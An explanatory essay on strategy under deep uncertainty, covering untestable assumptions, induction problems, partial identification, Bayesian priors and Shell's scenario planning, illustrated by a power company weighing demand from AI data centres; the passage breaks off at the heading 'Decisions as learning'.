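# Strategy as learning about the future, and the assumptions no plan can avoid

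## What is deep uncertainty, and what counts as an assumption?

Planning under deep uncertainty is a branch of decision research about choices that people must make before anyone can say how likely the possible futures are. Its methods developed around long-term commitments such as flood defences, water supplies, airports and military doctrine, where the people who pay must decide before they can see how the coming decades turn out. Researchers in the field now mostly look for plans that do acceptably well in many futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one. They also look for ways to notice early that a plan is going wrong. Both searches begin with the assumptions behind the plan.

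### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The difference depends on whether a case belongs to a group of similar cases. An insurer does not know which house will burn this year, but it has records of thousands of houses and can spread the losses over all of them. A manufacturer wondering whether a new product will sell has no such group to consult, because the situation is close to unique.

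Knight qualified this by noting that people who face a single unmeasurable case still tend to express their opinion as odds, and then treat those odds like any others. Under uncertainty in Knight's sense, people can still name a probability, but no calculation or record of past cases supports it. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, similarly distinguished roulette from matters such as the prospect of a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention. Of the latter, Keynes wrote, "We simply do not know", but people have to act anyway, and so they behave as if they had done the calculation.

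### Deep uncertainty

The phrase "deep uncertainty" came later. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes took it from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and gave it a definition of their own in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study for RAND, an American research organisation. Uncertainty is deep when the analysts do not know, or the people who must decide together cannot agree on, at least one of these:

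- which models describe how the parts of a system affect one another;
- which probabilities to attach to the main unknowns in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), the field's first general textbook, adopted this definition. Its introduction gives good examples of the problems with models and with probabilities. Most forecasts of passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators. Better data on the causes they did include would not have corrected the forecasts, because the models were missing other causes. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still carried fewer passengers than forecasters had predicted.

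Climate is the standard example of deep uncertainty about probabilities. Many researchers hold that nobody can derive a reliable probability distribution for future climates, since too much depends on future emissions. Others reply that when experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. Both sides have a point, and their dispute itself fits the definition of deep uncertainty.

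The 2003 study deals with disagreement over values in its worked example, sustainable development over the coming century. It ranked the possible futures by four value systems because the people with a stake in the question want different things. Even someone who knew exactly what each policy would bring could not say which was best until those people agreed on what counts as better.

This definition goes well beyond Knight, who was concerned with whether a probability has any basis. Under the newer definition, a decision can be deeply uncertain even when everyone involved is confident, provided they are confident of different things. This arguably stretches the word "uncertainty", since a disagreement over values is not ignorance about the future, but the reason for doing so is practical. Conventional decision analysis needs one agreed model, one set of probabilities and one scale of value,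 and Lempert, Popper and Bankes pointed out that it may end in gridlock if the parties cannot agree on these. Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016), in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, add that deep uncertainty also arises because people often make a series of decisions over time, each of which changes the system that the next one has to deal with.

Deep uncertainty is the highest of four levels that Marchau and colleagues place between complete certainty and total ignorance. They illustrate the lower three with examples from daily life. At level 1, the past is a good enough guide, as with rubbish collection. At level 2, people can use probabilities, as when choosing a supermarket queue. At level 3, people can name a few plausible futures but can't say how likely each is, and a simple precaution such as leaving an umbrella in the car is enough. At level 4, either there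 are very many plausible futures or people know only that they do not know. Placing a problem on this scale is itself a judgement, and planners can easily underestimate the uncertainty, because after thinking of a few futures they may conclude that there are only a few.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or about how likely it is. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test a plan rather than to predict. EFRAG's *Scenario* entry, in the glossary for the European Union's company reporting standards, likewise describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed the definitions in the planning literature and found more agreement than planning scholars tend to admit. Scenarios concern the future and the outside forces at work in it, are possible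 and plausible, take the form of a story, and come in sets of real alternatives. Having a set matters in practice because a scenario on its own is easily mistaken for a forecast.

Scenarios and forecasts are not completely separate, though, because calling a story plausible is already a claim about its chances. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, complains that people who build scenarios neglect forecasting, and that it remains unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories. The two differ mainly in how they are used. A forecast fails if the event doesn't happen, but a scenario that never happens may still have exposed a weakness in a plan.

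A plan is a set of actions within the planner's control: what to do, how much of it, where and when. ("Strategy" and "policy" mean the same thing here.) A forecast alone doesn't yield a plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews attempts to predict when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It points out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because their aims, options and tolerance for risk differ. It also notes that a forecast of a 20 percent chance of some event gives an official very little information about whether a given action would change that chance.

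### What an assumption is

An assumption is an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies a plan. This definition is slightly shortened from *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army that set out a five-step method for finding and watching assumptions.

The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true. It is a fact that the sun has risen in the east for two centuries, but it is a judgement, if a very safe one, that it will do so for two more. Dewar and colleagues also count "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement, because the number came from indirect measurement. Some people would have argued vehemently that the Russian army's place as the main military threat to the United States was a plain fact. If planners listed only the assertions they thought doubtful, they would miss the judgements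 they had come to treat as facts, and Dewar and colleagues expected those to cause the worst disruptions.

Assumptions may be explicit or implicit. Planners may choose an explicit assumption themselves or be ordered to make it, as when they are told to suppose that NATO will still exist in fifteen years. People may not notice an implicit assumption, such as the belief that the top of the salt shaker is always screwed on, or they may notice it and prefer not to mention it. The Army's planning documents rested on the unstated assumption that there would still be a separate Army fifteen years later.

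Planners make more assumptions when they face more uncertainty. In *A taxonomy of assumptions*, a chapter of a 2002 book that developed the method further, James Dewar explains that planners have to guess to reduce the uncertainties to a manageable few before they can make progress.

### When evidence could settle an assumption

Assumptions differ in when evidence about them arrives relative to when the planner commits. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of someone planning a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. Dewar does not sort the assumptions behind the dinner by when evidence arrives, but we can easily do so if we treat the couple's setting out as the moment of commitment.

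- **Now.** The guest likes seafood. The host can ask.
- **In time.** The evening will be warm and dry. Nobody knows this when the host books, but the forecast that morning and a look at the sky will settle it near enough, while there is still a chance to ask for a table indoors.
- **Too late.** The car will not break down on the way. The couple find out only after they have set out.
- **Never.** The evening would have gone worse at the other restaurant. They did not go there, and no later evidence can show how that evening would have gone.

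An assumption is untestable if no evidence obtainable before the decision could settle it, which covers both the "too late" and "never" kinds. An untested assumption is one that nobody has checked yet. The host's assumption that the guest likes seafood is untested, and it could ruin the evening if it is wrong, but the host can settle it by asking. People who mistake an untested assumption for an untestable one skip a check they could have made. The opposite mistake may lead them to delay a decision for evidence that will not arrive before the deadline.

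An untestable assumption can still be safe to make. Nobody can verify today that the sun will rise in the east for the next two centuries, but there is no reason to doubt it. There can also be evidence for an assumption that can't be tested. A car with a good service record is more likely to run properly on Friday than one that has been acting up, although neither record settles what will happen. The sorting depends on the date of the decision, so a planner who can postpone the decision may turn a "too late" assumption into an "in time" one, though the delay usually has drawbacks.

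### A power company and its data centres

A hypothetical power company has to decide whether to build a new power station. Several developers want to build data centres, the large halls of computers on which firms train and run AI models, in the region it supplies, and the station would serve them. A station takes years to build and then runs for decades. If the company builds it and the data centres never open, or later close, its customers or owners will pay for an idle plant. If it doesn't build and the demand comes, it will run short of power or lose the business to another region. The board must vote by a fixed date, after which the site goes to someone else.

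Knight wrote that a producer has to estimate both what its own operations will yield and what people will want by the time the goods are ready. The company's engineers can say a good deal about the output of a power station. Demand is harder to estimate because it depends on how AI develops, which is deeply uncertain in every respect. More efficient chips and models cut the electricity each task needs, but cheaper tasks may lead people to run many more of them, so analysts can disagree about the right model of demand. They also have no agreed probabilities. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In the large expert survey they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year. Values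 differ too, as households in the region want low bills, the town council wants jobs, and other people care most about emissions.

Three of the company's assumptions differ in when they can be checked. The first is that the developers who have applied for a connection control the land they name. Nobody at the company has checked this, but a clerk could do so now in the land register. The second is that the first data centre will draw as much power as its developer has applied for. It opens some months before the vote, so the company can check the meter in time. The third is that firms will go on wanting this much electricity in this region for most of the station's working life. Evidence on that will come only after the company has spent the money. The meter reading is no substitute, because a busy data centre this year is weak evidence about demand from AI systems that nobody has yet designed.

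### What "future-learning" means

The board could choose the best available forecast of demand, build or not build accordingly, and treat the matter as closed. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a short introduction to the field, calls this "predict-then-act" and blames it for overconfidence among experts. The alternative is future-learning, which treats strategy as a continuing process of finding out what the future may hold and revising the plan accordingly. Marchau and colleagues have a similar contrast in mind when they recommend that planners "monitor and adapt". For the company, future-learning might mean building in stages and deciding beforehand which news about demand would lead the board to stop.

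The label covers several traditions. One is scenario planning, whose leading writers, among them van der Heijden, de Geus and Schwartz, regard learning as a key part of the exercise. Yet Burt and Nair (2020), in *Rigidities of imagination in scenario planning*, find it surprising that the field has made so little use of research on how organisations learn. Adaptive planning, which owes much to Dutch researchers, builds learning into the plan. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, by Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, the planner commits to short-term actions and sets up a framework to guide later ones. In anticipatory action learning, senior managers question their assumptions and consider alternative futures before they carry out a strategy. Burke (2021) presents this approach to chief executives in *Anticipatory Action Learning, Leadership, Strategy and Foresight*. Dewar's work on assumptions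 also belongs under the label.

These groups publish in different places and do not always read one another. Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel reviewed only the adaptive approaches in *Adapt or Perish* (2013) and found even those papers scattered across many journals and policy fields. The groups also want learning to change different things. Scenario planners mostly hope to change what managers notice and discuss, whereas adaptive planners want to change what an organisation has committed to do when conditions shift, so evidence that one approach works only weakly supports the other.

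## Why does every plan rest on something that cannot be tested?

Planners can learn only from what has already happened. To apply what they learn to the future, they need at least one assumption that they cannot derive from any record of the past. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have reached this conclusion by separate arguments, which do not all have the same scope. Hume's argument applies to every prediction, whereas Popper's applies only to predictions that depend on future discoveries.

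### Hume on the past and the future

The Scottish philosopher David Hume published the oldest of these arguments in 1739 and a shorter version in 1748. People who have always found bread nourishing expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one. That reasoning seems to need the further premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

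In the encyclopedia entry *The Problem of Induction*, Leah Henderson explains why Hume thought nobody could support the premise that the future will resemble the past. Pure reasoning, as in arithmetic, can prove a claim only if denying it is a contradiction, and Hume observed that "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". The alternative is to argue from experience that the future will resemble the past because it has so far, but that already assumes the premise.

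Hume's argument applies equally to every assumption about the future, so it cannot help a planner choose between plans. It counts as much against the assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow as against the assumption that demand for electricity will double. Hume thought that habit drives such inferences and that this instinct may serve people better than reasoning would, so he did not advise people to stop making them. A planner can conclude from Hume that every plan contains some untestable assumption, but not that any particular assumption is doubtful.

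Some philosophers doubt that all predictions rest on a single principle. According to a newer edition of Henderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, they think each inference rests on its own narrower factual assumption. That assumption needs support from another inference, which has its own assumption, and so on, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. John Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, while others think it leads to the same scepticism as before.

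For planning, the regress is the more useful picture, because people can examine a narrow assumption. An engineer who relies on a turbine's service record assumes that next year's fuel will be like last year's, and can check this against the fuel contract. The contract in turn depends on the supplier's reliability. The engineer eventually reaches an assumption that cannot be checked, but has learned something from the earlier checks.

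### Rival extrapolations of the same record

Anyone who assumes that the future will resemble the past still has to decide in which respects. A person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect this to continue for ever. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem precise by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it by then. Every emerald examined before that date is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first statement implies that the next emerald examined after that date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

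The problem with "grue" also arises with ordinary numbers, so it isn't just a trick with words. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Someone observes that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. The obvious guess is that it leaves every number unchanged, so 0 stays 0. But another rule, which takes the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, also fits all three observations, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0.

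The observations do not exclude the second formula, though hardly anyone would choose it. The usual defense of the first, that it is simpler, replaces one assumption with another, because how simple a rule looks depends on the language it is written in. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) therefore counts the choice of language as part of the assumption. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) writes that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

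Rival extrapolations can arise in ordinary planning. Ten years of rising electricity demand may fit steady growth and the lower half of an S-shaped curve about equally well, but the S-shaped curve soon levels off. Knowledge of causes can help in choosing between extrapolations. Manski points out that a scientist who understands colour as a matter of light, and who assumes that physical properties are stable, has grounds for preferring "green" to "grue". The scientist still relies on an assumption, but it has far more support than the one it replaces.

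### When a prediction fails

Predictions rarely follow from one assumption alone, so a failed prediction often does not show which assumption was wrong. Suppose the power company expects the first data centre to draw 100 megawatts by the autumn. It has assumed that the developer's application was accurate, that the building would open on schedule, that it would attract customers, and that the meter works. If the meter shows 60 megawatts, at least one of these assumptions is false, but a manager committed to the high forecast can blame the builders for a delay and keep the forecast.

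Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem, who wrote about it in 1906, and W. V. Quine, who took it further in 1951. Its strong form is that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Manski remarks that the name is famous in philosophy but entirely absent from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. Econometricians find it too obvious to discuss that data lead to conclusions only when combined with assumptions.

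The thesis makes it hard to tell which assumption is at fault, but checking still helps. The company can send a technician to test the meter and ask the builders for their dates. Those checks also rest on assumptions, though usually safer ones. A manager who has to invent a new excuse every quarter becomes less believable. The company can also agree, before the reading comes in, which assumption a low figure would count against.

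### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert gave Hume's worry a mathematical form. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning rules perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem has the same weight.

Suppose a string of bits begins 1, 1, 1 and has three more bits to come, which gives eight possible continuations. Three people predict each new bit after seeing the ones before it. The first predicts that each bit will match the one before it, the second predicts that it will differ, and the third always predicts 1. The table shows how many of the three predictions each person would get right for each continuation.

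| Continuation | Repeat the last bit | Switch from the last bit | Always predict 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 0 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The averages are equal, and the opening run of three 1s makes no difference, because whatever someone predicts at a given step, the next bit is 1 in half of the remaining continuations and 0 in the other half. The spread of scores is also the same in each column. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, note that this holds for all 128 possible rules for predicting three such outcomes.

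Choosing the rule with the best record over many strings does not by itself do any better. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies when each past problem is treated as a single observation. In their toy version of evolution, each creature follows a fixed rule and survives the day only if its answer is right. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, despite their perfect records. David Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists, one who adopts whichever method did best on data held back for testing and another who adopts whichever did worst. Over all possible problems, the second does as well as the first.

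This sounds absurd because of the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every continuation the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, as it is with tosses of a fair coin. Wolpert calls the equal weighting a tool for proving theorems and does not recommend it as a belief about the world, but he insists that anyone who trusts a particular method must argue for a different weighting. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) does so on the grounds that the problems people face share a good deal of structure, which suits the methods they use. This is very plausible, but the evidence comes from problems people have already met, which leaves open Hume's question of whether the next one will resemble them.

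A weaker result, which needs no averaging, is that any rule that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that constructs such a situation. For any prediction rule that a computer can run, we can build a string of bits by always choosing a next bit to which the rule gave a probability of at most one half. The rule never learns the pattern, although the string is regular enough that a program can generate it and a second rule could predict it without error.

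Every method of prediction suits only some kinds of world, so whoever picks a method assumes that ours is one of them. People who test a plan against a set of futures make a similar assumption when they choose the set.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by setting a more modest goal, in which a predictor need not beat methods that nobody could use, such as one that already contains next year's sports results. They define an ideal predictor that starts from all the information someone has, and prove that another method can beat it only to the extent that the other method already contains information about the data. This is a good reason not to worry about such methods, but it helps less in practice, because no computer can run the ideal predictor and a predictor that is hard to beat can still be wrong.

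### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper argued in a 1957 book that nobody can predict the future course of history and that there can be no science of history comparable to physics. The polemical blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes his argument. His first premise is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and his second is that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. Popper considered the second premise decisive because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow"; anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it.

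That reason is sound for the content of a discovery, but planners often need to know much less. An energy analyst may correctly predict that solar panels will become cheaper without having any idea how. Popper partly accepted this limit. His argument allows predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and rules out predictions of history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the outcome.

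The blog post uses Popper's arguments against forecasts of humanity's long-term future, including forecasts about AI. Max Daniel had objected that climate forecasts face the same difficulty and differ from AI forecasts only in degree. The post answers him with Popper's distinction between laws and trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravitation holds everywhere, but a trend such as the growth in the number of transistors on a chip can stop at any time.

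The distinction is good, but it does not separate climate from AI as neatly as the post suggests. Physics helps scientists estimate how much warming a given quantity of carbon dioxide will cause, but that quantity depends on what people will burn in 2070, and so partly on technologies that nobody has invented. Climate forecasts therefore rest on both laws and trends. The post also goes too far when it calls predicting artificial general intelligence within 50 years nonsensical. People can expect researchers to make the missing discoveries even if, as Popper argued, nobody can describe those discoveries in advance.

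The argument weakens any forecast the power company makes of demand thirty years from now, but it barely affects the engineers' estimate of how much the station can generate.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts alter the events they are about, which is called reflexivity. Moore's Law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. His observation later became a target. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that firms, investors and governments could coordinate their plans. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry recognised that a firm that did not keep to that rate would fall behind its competitors.

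The long run of data that fits Moore's Law is weaker evidence than it appears, because it cannot show how fast chips would have improved if nobody had published the forecast. Testing that would require a second history of the industry without the forecast.

Forecasts can also defeat themselves. If officials warn of a power shortage and companies respond by building more plants, the shortage may never come. The forecast will then be false, even though the officials may have been right about what would have happened without the warning. Sarma and colleagues expect both kinds of effect in AI, where optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up the work, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. On a smaller scale, if the power company announces that the region will have ample electricity, it may attract the developers whose demand it was trying to estimate.

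Reflexivity, in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, affects only forecasts that people hear about and can act on. It doesn't affect an astronomer's forecast of a comet's path. Forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reactions, and a self-fulfilling forecast can help people coordinate.

### What more data cannot settle

The arguments so far show that assumptions are necessary. For one large class of problems, Manski's work also measures how much of a conclusion comes from the assumptions and how much from the data. Suppose the power company asks the businesses in its region whether they expect to use more electricity in ten years. Of those it asks, 80 percent answer, and half of these say yes. The company wants to know what share of all the businesses would say yes.

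Those who answered yes make up half of 80 percent, or 40 percent of the total. If none of the silent 20 percent would have said yes, the true share is 40 percent. If all of them would have, it is 60 percent. In general the true share is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × s,

where s is the share of yes among the silent businesses, and the survey provides no information about s. So the true share lies somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. Manski calls a quantity "partially identified" when the data and the assumptions confine it to a range like this without fixing a single value.

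To report the single figure of 50 percent, the company has to assume that the silent businesses resemble those that replied. It cannot test this assumption with the survey, or with a larger one. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it does not solve what statisticians call a problem of identification. If the company surveyed a million businesses and the same share did not reply, the range would still be 20 points wide. The assumption may still be testable with better data, for example if someone telephoned a few of the silent businesses and got answers.

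The company can also make a moderate assumption, such as that between 30 and 70 percent of the silent businesses would say yes, which narrows the range to between 46 and 54 percent. Stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible, and in 2003 Manski called this loss of credibility the "law of decreasing credibility". An analyst therefore has to decide how much credibility to give up for precision.

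In practice, people mostly choose precision. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) reports that survey designers usually weight the answers as if nonresponse were random, although this is implausible for voluntary surveys. Manski blames incentives, since both the scientific community and the public reward strong findings. He calls the result "incredible certitude".

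However, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran considered such worst-case ranges in the 1950s and gave them up because they were often very wide. When researchers apply the method to the average effect of a medical treatment, the range often includes zero, so a doctor cannot tell whether the treatment helps or harms. Manski answers that researchers should admit when the data support nothing narrower, and then look for modest assumptions that would narrow the range.

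One of Manski's examples involves the patients of three doctors. Suppose the data show a survival rate between 40 and 70 percent for the first doctor's patients, between 20 and 60 for the second's, and between 50 and 100 for the third's. If all three groups have the same chance of survival, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 percent. This narrower range is useful, but it depends on the assumption that the groups have the same chance of survival.

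Every decision has a gap like the one in the survey, because nobody observes the results of the option they did not take. Medical researchers can address this by assigning treatments at random, which makes it reasonable to assume that the two groups would have responded alike to the same treatment. The power company has only one region and one site, so it cannot randomize the decision to build across hundreds of cases.

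### When priors wash out

Bayesian reasoning starts with a prior, the probability that someone gives to each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Sterkenburg describes the prior, on the standard view, as an expression of assumptions that have no absolute justification. These assumptions matter little when people with different priors reach the same conclusions, but that happens only sometimes.

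Suppose two people draw balls from an urn, putting each one back, and want the probability that the next ball will be white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula which, for two colours, is

(white balls drawn + k) / (all balls drawn + 2k).

k measures how firmly someone believed at the start that the two colours were equally common. After 90 white balls in 100 draws, a person with k = 1 puts the probability of drawing white at 0.89, and a person with k = 50 puts it at 0.70. After 9,000 white balls in 10,000 draws, both put it at 0.90, because their initial beliefs now have little effect on the estimate.

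David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. As *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) explains, repeated revision leads people to agree if their opinions were compatible to begin with. In the standard version, opinions are compatible when nothing one person considers possible has probability zero for the other. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) treats such agreement as arguably the best available substitute for objectivity.

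Sterkenburg gives a limit on how much a poor prior can worsen predictions. Someone who combines many forecasters, and starts by giving one of them a weight of only 1 in 1,000, will never fall behind that forecaster by more than a fixed amount, however long the series. On the usual scale, that amount is about the loss from giving even odds on ten yes-or-no questions. This is trivial over 10,000 predictions, but a board that decides on a new power station once in thirty years would need three centuries to face ten such questions, so its prior still matters a great deal.

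More data does not help someone who has ruled out the truth from the start. Bayes' rule revises a prior probability by multiplying it, so a prior of zero stays at zero. Someone who is certain that nobody will tamper with an urn will keep attributing a long run of black balls to bad luck.

Priors also persist when the evidence does not bear on the disagreement. The odds between two hypotheses change only if the evidence is more likely under one than under the other. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit every emerald observed before the chosen date equally well, so someone who began by thinking green a thousand times more likely than grue will still think so after observing a million emeralds before that date. The businesses that did not reply to the survey raise the same problem. An analyst who believes that 10 percent of them would say yes puts the true share at 42 percent,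 and one who believes that 90 percent would say yes puts it at 58 percent. A survey of a million businesses with the same pattern of replies would leave the same gap between their estimates. Disputes about demand after the power station opens are similar if both sides expected the same demand before it opened.

### Comparing assumptions that nobody can test

People can compare assumptions that they cannot test, so planners are not free to assume whatever they like, even if every plan rests on an untestable assumption.

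Planners can first check whether their assumptions are consistent. If the company forecasts high demand by assuming that electricity will stay cheap, and high revenue by assuming that electricity prices will rise, it can see that something is wrong without waiting for evidence from the future. Large organisations easily make this mistake because different departments write the two forecasts. However, a consistent set of assumptions may still be false.

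Planners can also look at how similar assumptions have turned out. If past applicants for a connection mostly used half the power they had asked for, the company has a reason to doubt the next application. Hume would correctly reply that this relies on the past as a guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a contrary thinker who expects the usual pattern to stop. Because this method has always failed, the thinker concludes that it is about to succeed. No track record will refute such a person, but the company does not have to persuade one. Anyone who makes plans already treats experience as some kind of guide, and by that standard some assumptions have much better records than others.

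Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning methods in a similar way. Once the user has supplied a model of the problem, mathematics can show that some methods use the data better than others, although it cannot show that the model is right.

The weak point is deciding which cases are similar. A data centre may resemble an aluminium smelter, which uses a great deal of power for decades, or a telephone exchange, which shrank as the technology improved. This is a practical form of Goodman's problem, and the planner has to argue for one comparison or the other from what is known about the causes. That argument is much harder to make when there are no close precedents, which is one reason people disagree about how far AI safety should rely on experiments.

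Finally, planners can ask how much a decision depends on an assumption. The company assumes that the sun will keep rising, but this doesn't affect whether to build the station, since every option would fail if the assumption were false. Whether assumptions about the silent businesses matter depends on the company's threshold for building. If it would build as long as at least 35 percent of businesses expect to use more power, any figure between 40 and 60 percent leads to the same decision, and nobody needs to assume anything about the silent ones. If it would build only above 50 percent, the decision depends entirely on businesses that never replied, so the company has good reason to telephone them.

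## How can planning be a way of learning about the future?

The power company can telephone the businesses that ignored its survey, but not its customers of 2045. It can, however, question its managers, who already have beliefs about those customers and will act on those beliefs. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell developed this approach in the 1970s and 1980s. Two of them, Pierre Wack and Arie de Geus, concluded that a written plan matters less than how decision-makers understand the world.

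### Shell before the oil shock

*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the first of two *Harvard Business Review* articles, describes how Shell's planners came to this view. In 1965 the company had introduced a system for planning six years ahead, on the assumption that the oil business would keep growing. Longer-term studies soon cast doubt on this, finding that spare oil supply would run out, that the Middle East would have to meet the extra demand, and that governments there would not want to pump so much. In 1971 Shell began trying scenarios as an alternative.

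The first set contained four scenarios. One continued existing trends, and the others supposed much higher taxes in the oil-producing countries, low economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power. Each was consistent and together they covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could not use them. Wack did not think they were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, though, they could draw on geological theory and on similar sites elsewhere. The scenarios gave them a range of outcomes but no way to judge what would cause one rather than another.

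The planners studied what each oil-producing country would want. They expected Iran's reserves to start falling within a few years, after which Iran would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income from producing as much as the oil companies hoped, so it would gain by leaving some in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. The planners found no country with both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, so no government had a strong reason to supply the growth everyone was counting on.

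In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six new scenarios to top management. In three of them, oil became scarce and prices rose sharply by the end of 1975. In the other three, there was enough oil. The planners included these to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, required oil companies to make large finds in every region at once, and producing countries to run down their reserves to suit their customers. It also required that there be no war, accident or surge in demand, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of yielding enough oil. Even if there were only three regions, and their chances were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be less than 3 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

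### What the first scenarios failed to change

After the presentations, top management decided to use scenarios more widely and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. The planners then presented the scenarios to the next level of managers, in long meetings that the audience clearly appreciated. Over the following months, however, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

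The managers already had the information. Art Kleiner writes in *The man who saw the future*, a 2003 profile of Wack in strategy+business, that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland believed everybody in the oil industry already knew that change in the Arab world would upset the existing order, but that nobody was prepared to act. "Everybody" is probably too strong, since Kleiner also writes that most oil executives expected tensions in the Middle East to subside.

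Wack concluded that managers choose among the options that make sense within their own mental model of the business, so even a good report will not change their choices unless it changes that model. From then on, the planners aimed to change the model. Their 1973 scenarios treated the disruption as certain and only its timing and size as open. For managers who still hoped to go on expanding, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to show them what they would lose by preparing too early. The planners also spelled out what the crisis would mean for each part of the company, telling exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining and shipping managers that their industry would become a low-growth one.

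In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. The planners had expected the break to come two years later, but they had understood what would cause it. According to strategy+business, they had warned that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13.

It is hard to tell how much the scenarios changed. Wack wrote that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, but those events must have changed minds at every other oil company too. Kleiner credits the scenarios with helping Shell to prosper more than its rivals, and Shell may well have reacted sooner. But this is one company, and much of the story comes from Wack, who ran the exercise. His admission that most of the company did not act in 1972 is more convincing than the success story, because it did not flatter him. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding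 of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, observed that Wack's two articles are among the most cited in the field, yet few researchers had followed them up with empirical work.

Shell's later record is mixed. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of the scenario team by two former Shell employees, reports that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company came close to shutting the team down at least three times. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, think the scenarios after 1973, though perhaps less brilliant, had far deeper effects because senior leaders took more ownership of them. Shell also had to train people and redesign its whole planning system.

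### Decisions as learning

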